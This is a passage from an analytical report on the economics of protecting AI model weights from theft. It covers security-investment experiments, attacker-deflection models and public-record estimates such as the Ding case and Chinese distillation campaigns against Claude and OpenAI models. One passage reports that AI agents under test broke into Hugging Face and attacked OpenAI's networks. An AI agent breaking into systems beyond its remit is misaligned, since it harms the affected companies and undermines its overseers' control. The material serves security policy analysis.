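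Shafran found that halving the price of investing for everyone raised the share of players who invested by at least 25 percentage points. Covering the full price for two players raised the share among the other five by only 6 to 9 points, which may have been due to chance. When those two players are counted, the schemes produced about the same number of investments per dollar.

This was a weak test of tipping, because two players were too few to tip the rest. With two certain investors, a player still needed three of the other four to invest. Another of Shafran's results is stronger evidence against cascades, which require people to react to others' investments. Players were no more likely to invest after a round in which investing would have been the best response to what the others did, but they were 9 percentage points more likely to invest after suffering a loss without protection.

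*Facilitating Pareto-Optimal Coordination by Subsidies in Deterministic and Stochastic Payoff Settings*, a working draft by Gong, Heal and colleagues (2011), reports a larger experiment with more encouraging results. The researchers put 288 people into 48 groups of six. Protection cost 32 units and a loss cost 100. An unprotected player had a 40% risk of its own and could also suffer from breaches at the others, so investing broke even when four of the other five invested. In some groups, two players paid only 10 for the first 20 rounds. All groups then played another 20 rounds at full price.

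Here too, two investors should not have been enough to tip the rest. Yet the subsidy usually improved coordination and raised the group's total earnings. Coordination stayed high after the subsidy ended in most groups where losses were random, but it declined when players instead lost fixed amounts equal to the average losses. Gong, Heal and colleagues suspect that the subsidy had displaced the other reasons players with fixed losses had for investing.

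The subsidy may have worked by changing what players expected of each other, since it could not alone have made investing worthwhile for the rest. That might also explain the difference from Shafran's result. His subsidised players weren't real people; they only lowered the other five players' chances of a loss. In the later experiment, players learned after each round how many of their group had invested. The draft's random version is closer to the problem of model theft, and its result supports the idea that temporary help can have lasting effects.

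In *Deterministic and Stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, Kunreuther, Silvasi and colleagues (2007) also found that people's willingness to invest depended partly on whether losses were random, and even more on whether they could learn what the other player had chosen. A developer that invests in secret, to avoid helping attackers, may therefore protect itself without leading other developers to invest.

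All these players decided individually, but companies decide in groups. Gong, Baron and Kunreuther, in *Group Cooperation under Uncertainty*, compared individuals with groups, using 202 subjects. Each side could pay 45 to remove its own 40% risk of losing 100, but still faced a 20% risk from the other side if that side did not pay. Not paying was better on average whatever the other side did, because the investment cost 45 and saved at most 40. The experiment tested free-riding, so it can't show whether a cascade would occur.

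| Type of loss | Individuals who invested | Groups of three that invested |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 22% | 52% |
| Fixed, with the same average | 78% | 32% |

Groups invested more than twice as often as individuals when losses were random, and less than half as often when losses were fixed. Recordings of 30 groups facing random losses help explain the pattern. In 11 of them, the group at least once rejected a member's suggestion not to invest, often because someone preferred the safer choice. In a follow-up paper, *Why do groups cooperate more than individuals to reduce risks?*, Gong, Baron and Kunreuther (2013) pointed to people's wish to avoid guilt and blame if a loss occurred.

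Executives may well share that wish, so a company could be more willing to invest than its expected costs suggest. But only 17% of the groups facing random losses had a member who worked out that holding back paid more on average. A developer whose analysts do this calculation may behave more like the groups facing fixed losses, half of which had such a member.

### Who the holdout might be

A holdout could be a developer outside any agreement, perhaps in a country whose government won't enforce it, or a new company that reaches the frontier after the others have made their arrangements. How much damage it does depends on what a thief would gain by breaching it. In the example with F, the other five all keep investing fully if the chance that a theft from F ends their lead is at most 12.5% a year. Starting a cascade from B is harder, and it brings in everyone only if that chance is about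 6% or less.

A developer that is far behind, as xAI was in mid-2026, can refuse to invest in security without undoing the others' efforts. Chinese developers would matter more if they closed the gap with American ones. The most damaging holdout would be a company that catches up in capability faster than in security. Such a company also has the most to gain from delaying that investment, because security work would slow its efforts to catch up.

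The other developers could try to pay F to invest. If A to E all invest once F does, together they save about $3 billion a year compared with nobody investing, far more than any of the security costs in the example. But F could use that figure to demand a high price.

A developer that publishes its weights differs from an ordinary holdout because nobody has to breach it to get its model. If that model is as good as the others', q is 1 for that developer, and the other developers' security has no value in preventing the shared loss, whatever they do. Their only remaining reason to invest is to avoid the losses that a breached developer bears alone. If these are half the total, security is worth 100 to each of the five, and only A invests, whereas all five invested when the losses were the same but the holdout was an ordinary one.

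As long as published models trail the frontier, the developers still have a shared lead to protect, but a shorter lag lowers L and therefore every value of security in the table. If L falls from 1,000 to 500, security is worth at most 100 even when all rivals invest. B, C, D and E then stop investing, and A stops once they have. To prevent this, the publisher would have to delay publication and give up whatever customers, outside contributions or influence it expects to gain by releasing its model early. Helping it secure its servers would not have the same effect.

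## Allowing for an attacker who picks the target

In the models so far, a breach is an accident that happens to each developer with a fixed probability. But when an attacker chooses the target, a developer's precautions can affect the choice. Kunreuther and Heal illustrate this with a burglar alarm. If a burglar picks one of *n* identical houses at random, each has a 1/*n* chance of being burgled. If one owner installs an alarm that always works and puts up a sign saying so, the burglar chooses among the other houses, and the risk to each rises to 1/(*n* − 1). With five houses, it rises from 20% to 25%. This is deflection, an attacker's move from a better protected target to a less protected one.

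An owner who tells only the police about the alarm doesn't divert burglars to other houses, because they can't tell which house to avoid. But if burglars know that some houses have hidden alarms, they may commit fewer burglaries everywhere. Kunreuther and Heal cite research by Ayres and Levitt on Lojack, a hidden device for tracing stolen cars. In high-crime areas, one more device benefited society by up to 15 times its cost, but buyers received less than a tenth of that benefit.

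Shavell (1991), in *Individual Precautions to Prevent Theft*, finds that when thieves can't see precautions, owners spend less than they would agree on as a group, because each ignores the general deterrence that hidden precautions create. When thieves can see them, owners spend too much if diverting a thief to somebody else is worth more to an owner than deterrence is worth to the group, and too little if it is worth less. Shavell assumes so many owners that no single one affects how often thieves steal. With five developers, one company's hidden defences make a fifth of the possible targets unprofitable, so deterrence should count for somewhat more in its decision.

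### When the attacker gives up

Thieves can also respond to better defences by trying harder. Varian considers one defender and one attacker, with the chance of a breach depending on the defender's effort minus the attacker's. For each side, he divides the cost of a unit of effort by what that side stands to gain. If the defender's ratio is lower, the attacker gives up and the defender makes just enough effort to deter it. If the attacker's ratio is lower, the defender has to make as much effort as it can.

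Varian's equations don't quite support this conclusion. He assumes that each extra unit of net effort adds less to the defender's security than the one before, which means that each extra unit of the attacker's effort achieves more than the one before. The condition Varian uses to find the attacker's best level of effort therefore gives the worst level, and the attacker does best by making either a full attempt or none.

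A simpler version gives the same dividing line. Suppose the developer chooses its effort first, and a thief must match that effort to get in. A unit of effort costs each side 1, and the model is worth 20 to the developer and 10 to the thief. The developer can spend 10 to make the theft unprofitable and protect a model worth 20. If the model is worth 30 to the thief, the developer would have to spend 30 to protect the same model, so it gives up.

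More generally, a developer can afford to keep a thief out if each dollar it spends on defence raises the thief's costs by more than the thief's prize divided by the developer's loss. If a foreign government values a stolen model at three times what the developer would lose, each dollar of defence has to raise that government's costs by more than three dollars.

### Which developer the thief robs

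A thief who can choose among several developers doesn't need to beat the best defences. Under a simple rule, the thief attacks the target with the largest value minus cost of attack, and attacks no one if no target would yield a profit.

Suppose the leading developer's model is worth 100 to a thief and costs 50 to steal, while a follower's model is worth 30 and costs 10. The thief would make 50 from the leader and 20 from the follower, so the thief targets the leader until its defences raise the cost of the theft to 80. Beyond that, the thief robs the follower, and further spending by the leader protects nobody. Real thieves differ in skill, so each step towards 80 would probably turn some of them away.

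If the harm from a theft equals the model's value to the thief, this deflection reduces the harm from 100 to 30. The law article *"Eggshell" Victims, Private Precautions, and the Societal Benefits of Shifting Crime* makes the same point about crime in general. People who would be hurt more by a crime tend to take more precautions, so precautions may shift crime towards people who would lose less.

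Deflection can also send a thief to a more valuable target. If the leader's model is worth 100 to the thief and costs 81 to steal, while the follower's is worth 30 and costs 10, the thief makes 19 from the leader or 20 from the follower, and so chooses the follower. If the follower raises the thief's cost to 12, the thief goes back to the leader, and a theft worth 100 replaces one worth 30. To prevent both thefts, stealing must cost 100 at the leader and 30 at the follower. A rule that set the cost at 65 for both would have the same total, but the thief would still make 35 by robbing the leader. However, the lead has recently changed hands every few weeks, so a rule with lower requirements for followers would often leave a new leader with a follower's defences.

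Now suppose both models are worth 100, and stealing them still costs 50 for the leader's and 10 for the follower's. The thief would make 50 from the leader and 90 from the follower, so it targets the follower, and the leader's extra spending doesn't benefit society. If the follower raises the cost of stealing its model above 50, the thief switches to the leader and gets an equally good model. The theft stops only when both costs reach 100. The weakest-link rule holds exactly here, since the thief's profit is always 100 minus the lower of the two costs.

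### Paying not to be the easiest target

The follower in that second case may still want to send the thief to the leader, because a breached developer bears some losses alone. Suppose a thief robs one of five developers each year, picking at random among those that are visibly unprotected. A developer that pays for protection cannot have its own systems breached. A robbed developer loses 1,000 in each row of the table, and the shared part of that loss falls on all five developers whichever one is robbed. Each figure is the most that protection is worth to a developer.

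| Rivals already protected | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss entirely private | 200 | 250 | 333 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 600 private, 400 shared | 120 | 150 | 200 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Loss entirely shared | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

When the developers share the whole loss, a developer gains nothing by deflecting the thief to another, and protection is worth buying only for the last developer to adopt it, as in Anarchia. When some of the loss is private, each developer has a reason to adopt protection earlier, and each one that does raises the risk to the rest. Deflection can therefore start a cascade of adoption that would not start if the risks were fixed. In the middle row, if protection costs 110, every developer buys it whatever the others do. Together they spend 550 to prevent a theft that would cost them 2,600.

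The first row shows how the same pressure can waste money. If protection costs 300, a developer whose four rivals are protected will pay for it to avoid being the only target. All five then spend a total of 1,500 to prevent one theft costing 1,000, which leaves everyone worse off than if no one had invested. In Kunreuther and Heal's airline model, by contrast, when full investment and no investment were both equilibria, everyone was better off with full investment.

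The waste is plainer if there is a sixth developer, F, that never invests. Suppose a theft from any developer causes a private loss of 600 and a shared loss of 400. If protection costs 90, the other five all buy it, because each would otherwise have at least a one-in-six chance of losing the 600. The thief then robs F every year. Each of the five has paid 90 to avoid an expected loss of 100, while F's expected private loss has risen by 500. The number of thefts and the shared loss are unchanged, but the five developers have spent a total of 450.

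If thieves can see defences perfectly, competition over protection may never settle. Shavell points out that a household could then avoid theft by being very slightly better protected than its neighbours, so each would keep trying to outdo the others. The only possible stable level is one so high that nobody steals, and an owner may prefer to spend nothing instead. Suppose two developers would each lose 60 if robbed, with no loss to anyone else, and each must spend 100 to make theft unprofitable. They outspend each other until one finds it cheaper to accept the theft and drops its defences. The other can then cut back too, and the competition begins again. Shavell avoids this by assuming that thieves judge precautions with some error, so a small advantage reduces the risk only a little.

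*Multidefender Security Games* (Lou and Smith, 2015) also finds that defenders with separate targets have reason to over-protect them, sometimes greatly. In its simpler models, the gap between what defenders achieve separately and what they could achieve together grows without limit as defenders are added. When failures can spread through a network, defenders can spend too much or too little, depending on the network's structure and how easily failures spread.

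### When one breach exposes everybody's secrets

de Witte, Frasca and colleagues (2019), in *Protecting shared information in networks*, show where overspending turns into underspending. Each member of a network has one confidential document and may pass copies to its contacts, who may pass them on. An attacker then strikes one member and, if successful, takes every document stored there. Before the attack, each member chooses its chance of repelling it, and each further improvement costs more than the last. A strategic attacker sees these choices and aims accordingly, though precise aim costs more than striking at random.

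Their formulas give the following results for five members in identical positions, with both cost parameters set to 1. The first column shows the average number of documents a member holds, including its own. The other columns show the chance of repelling an attack.

| Documents held | Members' choice, random attack | Members' choice, strategic attack | Best for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 56% | 20% |
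| 2 | 20% | 64% | 40% |
| 3 | 20% | 64% | 60% |
| 4 | 20% | 56% | 80% |
| 5 | 20% | 20% | 100% |

When members share no documents, a strategic attacker leads them to compete on security spending, each trying to look less inviting than the rest. This leaves them worse off than if they had no security at all. If a stolen document costs its owner 100, each member's expected loss plus spending comes to about 24, compared with 20 if nobody spends anything. When every member holds every document, a member gains nothing by deflecting the attacker to another member, who holds the same documents. Members then spend no more than they would against a random attack, which is far too little for the group.

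Having nearly equal models affects AI developers in much the same way as sending each other their models would. They belong near the bottom of the table, where they underspend, for the capability they share, but near the top for customer data and unpublished plans, which a thief can steal only from their owner. A developer could therefore overspend on guarding its own data while the group underspends on guarding its models.

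The group's best level of security is the same for random and strategic attacks, because the attacker gains nothing by choosing when everyone is equally protected. According to de Witte and colleagues, spreading protection so that all members are equally likely targets works better than leaving a few unprotected as "sacrificial lambs" to draw attackers away, as some earlier studies had suggested, at least when security gets steadily more expensive. Sacrificing one developer would be pointless if all had equal models, since the attacker could steal from it what the others were guarding. The analysis is limited by its assumption that the attacker always strikes somebody, which rules out deterring an attack through better security.

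### An attacker who has to guess

*Interdependent Defense Games* (Chan, Ceyko and Ortiz, 2012) adds an attacker to Kunreuther and Heal's model as another player. The attacker chooses one target or none, without seeing who has invested in security, and tries to maximize the damage minus the cost of the attack.

No fixed set of choices is stable in this game. If every member invested, the attacker would stay away, and then no member would want to pay for protection. If a member was sure to be attacked, it would invest, and the attacker would look elsewhere. The equilibrium is therefore a set of probabilities over each side's choices. These can represent how unsure each side is about the other, without implying that developers choose their security at random.

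Suppose there are five developers, and an attack on an unprotected one causes it an average loss of 100 and the others losses of 80 in total. Protection costs 15 and an attack costs 18. In equilibrium, the attacker strikes each developer with a probability of 15%, and nobody with a probability of 25%. A developer is then indifferent between paying 15 for protection and accepting an average loss of 15. Each developer is protected with a probability of 90%, so the attacker's average gain from an attack is 18, equal to its cost.

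If breaches did not harm the others, the developers would be protected with a probability of only 82%. Chan and colleagues find it reassuring that members invest more often when a breach would do more harm to others, although each considers only its own costs. Members do this because the greater harm makes them more attractive targets, which assumes that the attacker wants to do damage. A spy who wants a copy of a model gains nothing from harm to its owner's rivals, so the result fits sabotage better than theft.

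The outcome changes sharply once protection costs more than 20, a fifth of what an attack would cost its victim. At a cost of 30, no developer invests. The attacker is certain to strike one of them, but each has only a 20% chance of being the victim and would rather accept an average loss of 20 than pay 30. In one of Chan and colleagues' simulations, on a map of about 27,000 internet networks with invented costs, no network invested either. Each could expect that the attacker would probably choose another network. Frontier developers are far fewer, so each has much less reason to expect this.

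### Several attempts and several thieves

Chan and colleagues allow only one attack at a time, partly because the calculations otherwise become unmanageable. A real thief can try several developers, and will keep trying as long as another attempt is worth more than it costs. Suppose a model is worth 100 to a thief, a second copy is worth nothing, and each attempt on one of five developers has a 10% chance of success. The first attempt is worth 10. The second is worth 9, because it matters only if the first fails, and the next three are worth 8.1, 7.3 and 6.6.

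If each attempt costs 8, the thief makes three, with a 27% chance of at least one success. When one developer cuts its risk to 1%, the thief tries three of the others and the chance stays at 27%. A second developer's improvement doesn't change it either, but a third leaves only two worthwhile targets and lowers the chance to 19%. If an attempt costs 5, the thief tries all five developers, and the first improvement lowers the chance from 41% to 34%. A lower cost per attempt therefore makes a single developer's security more useful to the group, but it also makes a leak more likely.

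Chan and colleagues mention an earlier model in which each additional attack increases the chance that the attacker will be caught. This gives developers a reason to warn each other quickly, because a warning about a failed attempt at one company could make the next attempt riskier. A thief who stops after one or two attempts is less dangerous than one who tries every company.

Having several thieves matters most when they don't share what they steal. *The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests* (Chowdhury and Topolyan, 2016) analyzes a contest between a group of defenders who are only as strong as their weakest member and a group of attackers for whom only the best attack counts. The attackers also free-ride, and those who want the prize most may even leave all the work to one who wants it less. This could describe thieves who expect somebody to publish the stolen AI model, but rival governments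 would each want their own copy. If three governments each have an independent 10% chance of breaching the easiest target, the chance of at least one theft is about 27%.

Attackers may also prefer different targets. A spy could rank a developer with a mediocre model and millions of customers last, while a blackmailer ranks it first. An analyst therefore needs to apply the choice rule separately to each kind of attacker, and may find a different weakest link for each.

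Deflection can also happen inside one company. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a preliminary paper, models an attacker with a fixed amount of effort. In the model, better detection pushes that effort towards attacks that do irreversible harm. A developer that guards its weights well may likewise push thieves towards stealing its training methods, or towards posing as customers to copy the model's answers. The paper also finds that a system shared by many firms becomes a more attractive target if the prize grows with each firm and the effort needed to attack it doesn't. A cloud company that serves several developers may be such a target for someone who wants data about the developers' customers. The prize grows much less for someone who wants near-frontier capability, because five equivalent models are worth little more than one.

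### Defences that outsiders can't see

Developers don't publish their security levels, so a thief may have to guess who is the easiest target. The less thieves can see, the less incentive developers have to be more secure than their rivals, and the closer they come to Shavell's case of hidden precautions, where owners spend too little. An intelligence service can probably see more than a criminal, because it can spend months studying five companies before choosing one, while a criminal may know little more than what each company says about itself. The same defences can therefore lead an intelligence service to choose another company without affecting a criminal's choice.

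Visible security can also attract thieves by showing where the valuables are. *Private Protection against Crime when Property Value is Private Information* (2012) finds that this can lead owners to invest too little in protection, even though they benefit from diverting criminals to somebody else. Suppose a thief knows that one of two developers has an unreleased model worth 100, but not which one. Breaching either developer costs 10 and yields 50 on average, for an expected profit of 40. If the model's owner visibly raises its breach cost to 40 and so reveals that it has the model, the thief's profit from robbing it rises to 60. Public test scores already show how good released models are, so the problem mainly concerns models that a developer has not announced.

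### Choosing between the minimum and the probability form

The right formula depends on how well the attacker can compare developers and how many of them the attacker tries. Suppose there are five developers, and an attempt to break in has a 2% chance of success at the first, 5% at the second, 10% at the third and fourth, and 30% at the fifth. The table gives the chance of a leak for three kinds of attacker.

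| Attacker | Now | If the weakest improves from 30% to 10% | If the strongest improves from 2% to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries one developer at random | 11.4% | 7.4% | 11.2% |
| Tries only the easiest | 30% | 10% | 30% |
| Tries every developer | 47.2% | 32.1% | 46.7% |

The minimum rule fits a well-informed attacker who makes a single attempt, choosing among models of nearly equal value. It also fits an attacker who tries every developer and whose success depends on skill alone. If the models differ in value, the analyst should look, rather than for the lowest cost of attack, for the largest value minus that cost.

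The probability form, which multiplies the developers' chances of holding out, suits attackers who try every developer and whose success at one has little to do with their success at another. Examples include criminals who send the same fraudulent emails to staff at every developer, and separate attackers who each pursue a different company. When one developer is much weaker than the rest, the two forms give similar results. If one developer has a 50% chance of being breached and four others have a 1% chance each, an attacker who tries only the weakest has a 50% chance of success, and one who tries all five has a 52% chance of breaching at least one.

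The two forms differ most when developers are about equally secure. If one of them improves its security, the risk falls under the probability form but stays the same under the minimum rule. So for a developer that is already no weaker than its rivals, the choice of formula can determine whether its next million dollars would do more for the group if spent at its own company or at a rival's.

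## Estimating the inputs from the public record

Developers publish few of the numbers the formulas require, so an analyst has to work from court cases, companies' complaints about distillation, published safety policies and outsiders' guesses. There is almost no evidence for some inputs.

### How many developers count

In April 2026, American senators sent the same letter to nine companies, asking how they protect their models from Chinese espionage. According to Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026), the recipients were Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and xAI. The senators also asked whether the companies could stop Chinese actors from stealing their models (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). If the companies published their answers, those would be better evidence than most of what follows.

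Nine is a reasonable upper limit for the number of American developers, since a company can be worth asking about even if its model isn't close to the best. The test scores support a smaller number, about four for general capability (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta) and perhaps only two for a specific skill such as hacking. If each developer independently has a 10% chance of being breached, the chance of at least one breach is 19% with two developers, 34% with four and 61% with nine.

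### A theft of secrets at Google

The best-documented theft from a leading developer was by Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. He copied confidential files to a personal account from May 2022 to May 2023, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Prosecutors later counted more than 1,000 files. They covered the chips, networking and software that Google uses to train large models, and the Justice Department's description of them does not mention model weights. In December 2023, while still at Google, Ding downloaded the files to his own computer. Earlier that year he had founded a company in China that proposed to build systems for training large models, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

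A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew he would be helping the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). On 1 September the judge sentenced him to a day less than a year in prison. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

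In his August ruling, the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, but at sentencing he called it systematic and brazen. The first description is more worrying because it would mean that one employee took Google's secrets for a year without much skill, and Thiergart noted that most people look to Google as one of the leaders in security. A competent spy should find such theft easier, at least at companies with weaker controls.

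### Distillation campaigns

OpenAI began privately raising concerns about distillation in 2025, soon after DeepSeek released R1, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Says Chinese Rival DeepSeek Distilled US AI Models*. A House committee concluded that year that DeepSeek had very probably distilled OpenAI's models, as Mahmood (2026) noted in testimony to the same committee. In February 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclosed attempts to extract their models' capabilities, according to Just Security.

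Anthropic has published the most figures. The table combines those in its first disclosure, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), with those in its September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). It also includes further numbers from the September report that appear in Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026). An exchange is one request to Anthropic's model Claude and Claude's reply.

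| Disclosed | Company accused | Exchanges | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | MiniMax | Over 13 million | Not stated |
| February 2026 | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Not stated |
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Not stated |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| September 2026 | Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| September 2026 | DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
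| September 2026 | Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | June to July |

The numbers rose steeply, though some of the increase may come from better detection. They also depend on who Anthropic thinks was behind each account. Lawfare reported that Anthropic, in an earlier letter to lawmakers, attributed 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to Alibaba.

Others have since made similar accusations. On 8 September, American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation (EconoTimes, *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*, 2026). On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling its models on a wide scale (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026). Moonshot has previously denied building its models this way.

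These campaigns give the distiller only a partial copy of what a model can do, and nobody has measured how much that adds. Counting them as breaches would overstate the yearly breach risk, putting it close to 100%. Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that several other factors matter at least as much as distillation to Chinese companies' progress, including real innovation by their own engineers. The simplest way to allow for distillation is to adjust the baseline, which is how far the thief's own models trail the frontier. If distillation shortens that lag by a month, stealing weights gains the thief a month less, and the breach risk stays the same.

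The campaigns are better evidence of how quickly attackers change targets. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Zhipu reportedly tried to extract hacking skills from Fable, Anthropic's more advanced model, found its defences too strong and turned to the older Opus 4.6.

Distillers may also have moved between companies. Anthropic believes that new safeguards cut the data distillers could collect from its models by 90% to 99%. Anonymous sources cited in IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* say that DeepSeek and Moonshot then turned to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, where they found the defences looser. Nobody has published logs or other technical evidence for that claim. If it is true, Anthropic's spending deflected the distillers to OpenAI and raised OpenAI's risk, as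 the attacker models predict.

### Intrusions, and the missing theft of weights

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and in a separate incident agents attacked OpenAI's own internal networks through third-party software, according to CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say*. No outside thief was behind either incident, but both showed weaknesses that an outsider might use.

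None of these cases is a confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights, and no developer, court or government agency mentioned here has claimed that one occurred. This is reassuring only to the extent that such a theft would become public. If four developers have each had weights worth stealing for three years, the record covers 12 developer-years. The table shows the chance that the public record would contain no theft over that period.

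| Yearly risk per developer | If every theft becomes public | If half do | If one in ten does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 78% | 89% | 98% |
| 10% | 28% | 54% | 89% |
| 40% | 0.2% | 7% | 61% |

The empty public record therefore rules out a 40% risk only if thefts nearly always come to light, which is unlikely when the thief is a spy agency. We can't use the record to tell a 2% risk from a 10% one in any column.

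Another way to estimate breach risk is to multiply the chance that a capable attacker tries by the chance that it succeeds. In April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, told a House hearing that American developers could not protect their weights if the Chinese government decided to steal them (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, *Ranking Member Khanna and Select Committee Democrats Question Witnesses*). That is one witness's opinion, but it is consistent with the low security levels that outsiders have assigned to developers. If he is right, breach risk depends mostly on the chance that a state decides to try. A 20% chance of a serious attempt and a 50% chance of success give a 10% breach risk, while a 50% chance of an attempt and an 80% chance of success give 40%.

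Past rates may also understate the current risk. Anthropic found lone criminals using AI to run campaigns against many victims, which would have required a skilled team a year earlier. In one case, an intruder went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Defenders have the same tools, so it isn't certain whether the risk has risen or fallen, but a three-year average gives too much weight to the first year.

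### How well developers protect their weights

In May 2025, Thiergart guessed that most developers were between SL2 and SL3. She said researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops, though she expected developers to end the practice. AI Lab Watch, a newsletter on developers' safety practices, compared earlier versions of three developers' safety policies, so these companies may have promised more or less since.

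| Developer | Promise in its policy | AI Lab Watch's view |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A "High" standard, with a "Critical" one to follow | Vague, and roughly SL2 or slightly better |
| Google DeepMind | SL2 to SL4, rising with what a model can do | Only a recommendation, without the details that would make it credible |
| Anthropic | A standard called ASL-3, which it reports having met, and a later one against states | ASL-3 leaves out states that target Anthropic and probably many insiders |

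Anthropic's exception for insiders also matters for attacks by outsiders, because an outsider who takes over an employee's account can do whatever that employee can do. A company exposed to many of its own staff is therefore exposed to many hackers too. Most of Google DeepMind's levels apply to models more capable than those it had at the time, so they describe planned security. A company can't put that security in place immediately when a model turns out to need it. AI Lab Watch thinks reaching SL5 in less than a couple of years would be prohibitively expensive.

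Pressure on developers grew over the summer of 2026. In a letter of 2 September, Casar (2026), a member of the House of Representatives, told OpenAI that its account of the July incidents revealed serious security errors, both by the company and in outside software it relied on. CBS News reported that by then Anthropic was bringing in researchers from METR, a testing organisation, to help it understand similar incidents involving its own models. An analyst can use moves like these to judge which way a company is heading, but not to establish its security level.

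To estimate the breach risk, what these promises leave out is more useful than their labels. None of the three developers claimed at the time that it could stop a determined state, and Anthropic explicitly excluded that case. An analyst worried about criminals might therefore choose a risk of a few percent, and one worried about intelligence services might choose several times that.

### What protection costs

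No developer has published the cost of moving up a security level. RAND's 262 controls for SL3 describe the work but not what it would cost a particular company. An analyst can at best estimate the total from its components and see which ones affect it most.

Suppose a developer that spends $3 billion a year on research hires 100 more security staff at $500,000 a year each, for a total of $50 million. If the new rules also slow its research by 1%, that adds $30 million, bringing the total to $80 million. Stricter measures might slow research by 30%, which would cost $900 million. Even if staff and buildings cost another $100 million, they would account for only a tenth of the total.

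These figures are all invented, but they show why estimates of the cost of SL5 could differ so much. Thiergart expects that dividing up information as strictly as secret government programmes do would reduce AI companies' productivity by a prohibitive amount. AI Lab Watch also sees slower development as the main drawback. A developer could measure the slowdown by trying the rules on one team for a few months and comparing its output with that of similar teams.

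### What a breach costs its victim

The only court-ordered figure is very small. Ding has to pay a little over $189,000 in restitution, in addition to serving a prison term. The standard sentencing range was zero to six months. Federal guidelines recommend longer sentences for larger losses, so the court probably didn't find a large loss. But restitution leaves out most of what a developer cares about, such as lost competitive advantage, and Ding took plans for infrastructure rather than a model.

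No theft of weights has been confirmed, so nobody has been able to observe the cost of one, but an analyst can again estimate it by adding up the parts. Investigating a breach and rebuilding systems might cost $100 million, and losing customers might reduce profit by $400 million, for a private loss of $500 million. If customers never find out, the loss might be closer to $50 million or $100 million. If the thief also takes unpublished plans or the data of large corporate customers, the loss could run into billions.

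### What a rival's breach costs

Developers rarely say what they would lose if someone stole a competitor's model weights. The closest evidence is from 2025, when DeepSeek unsettled American markets by releasing a model that could compete with American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models*. Investors evidently thought that one new competitor could hurt many companies at once. But share prices also reflected worries about demand for chips, and the release involved no known theft of weights, so the market reaction doesn't measure the shared loss.

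Anthropic told lawmakers that distillation turns hundreds of billions of dollars of American investment into a subsidy for foreign competitors. That figure is what companies have spent, and a company that loses part of its lead does not necessarily lose the full value of that spending. Anthropic was also arguing for government action when it made this claim.

A more modest estimate is based on the value of the developers' lead. If a month's lead over the thief's own models is worth $125 million to each developer, and a theft wipes out four months, the shared loss is $500 million for each. The four months come from Epoch AI's estimate of how far open-weight models trailed in early 2026, but the value of a month is a guess. The loss shrinks as open-weight models improve. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Moonshot says its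 open-weight Kimi K3 trails the best closed models overall but beat Claude Fable 5 at rebuilding software projects from scratch. If that is right, a thief who wanted a model only for that task would gain nothing by stealing Fable 5.

Governments can reduce the shared loss after a theft by making the stolen capability harder to sell. In July 2026, the Treasury Secretary threatened sanctions over stolen intellectual property in Chinese open-source models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. Sanctions could keep some customers from buying a copy, but they would do little to stop a spy agency from using one in secret.

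### How much the losses overlap

If the private and shared losses are each $500 million, half of what a developer stands to lose is shared, so the overlap is 0.5. Nobody has measured the overlap directly, and each loss estimate could easily be off by a factor of ten.

American companies accuse DeepSeek and Moonshot of distilling both Claude and OpenAI's models. If one model's answers had given them everything the other's could, they would have had little reason to pay for both, except as a backup in case one company blocked them. So a second source probably adds something, which would put the overlap in what a distiller gains below 1. The overlap may be higher for stolen weights, because one complete model is a closer substitute for another than one partial copy is for another.

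### Suppliers that several developers share

A cloud company may store several developers' model weights. A contractor that prepares training data may know what each of them is working on, and a testing firm may have early access to their models. The same software package may run inside all of their networks. A thief who breaches one such supplier can reach several developers at once, a possibility that the assumption of independent breaches leaves out.

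Anthropic's September report describes a case from outside the AI industry. Criminals broke into a software company and used that access to take data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Each of those customers could have had excellent security of its own and still lost the data that the software company held.

If five developers each have an independent 10% risk of a breach in a year, the chance of at least one breach among them that year is 41%. If the whole risk instead comes from one shared supplier, the chance is 10%, but a breach exposes all five at once. If half of each developer's risk comes from the supplier, the chance is about 28%. In all three cases, each developer can expect one breach every ten years on average.

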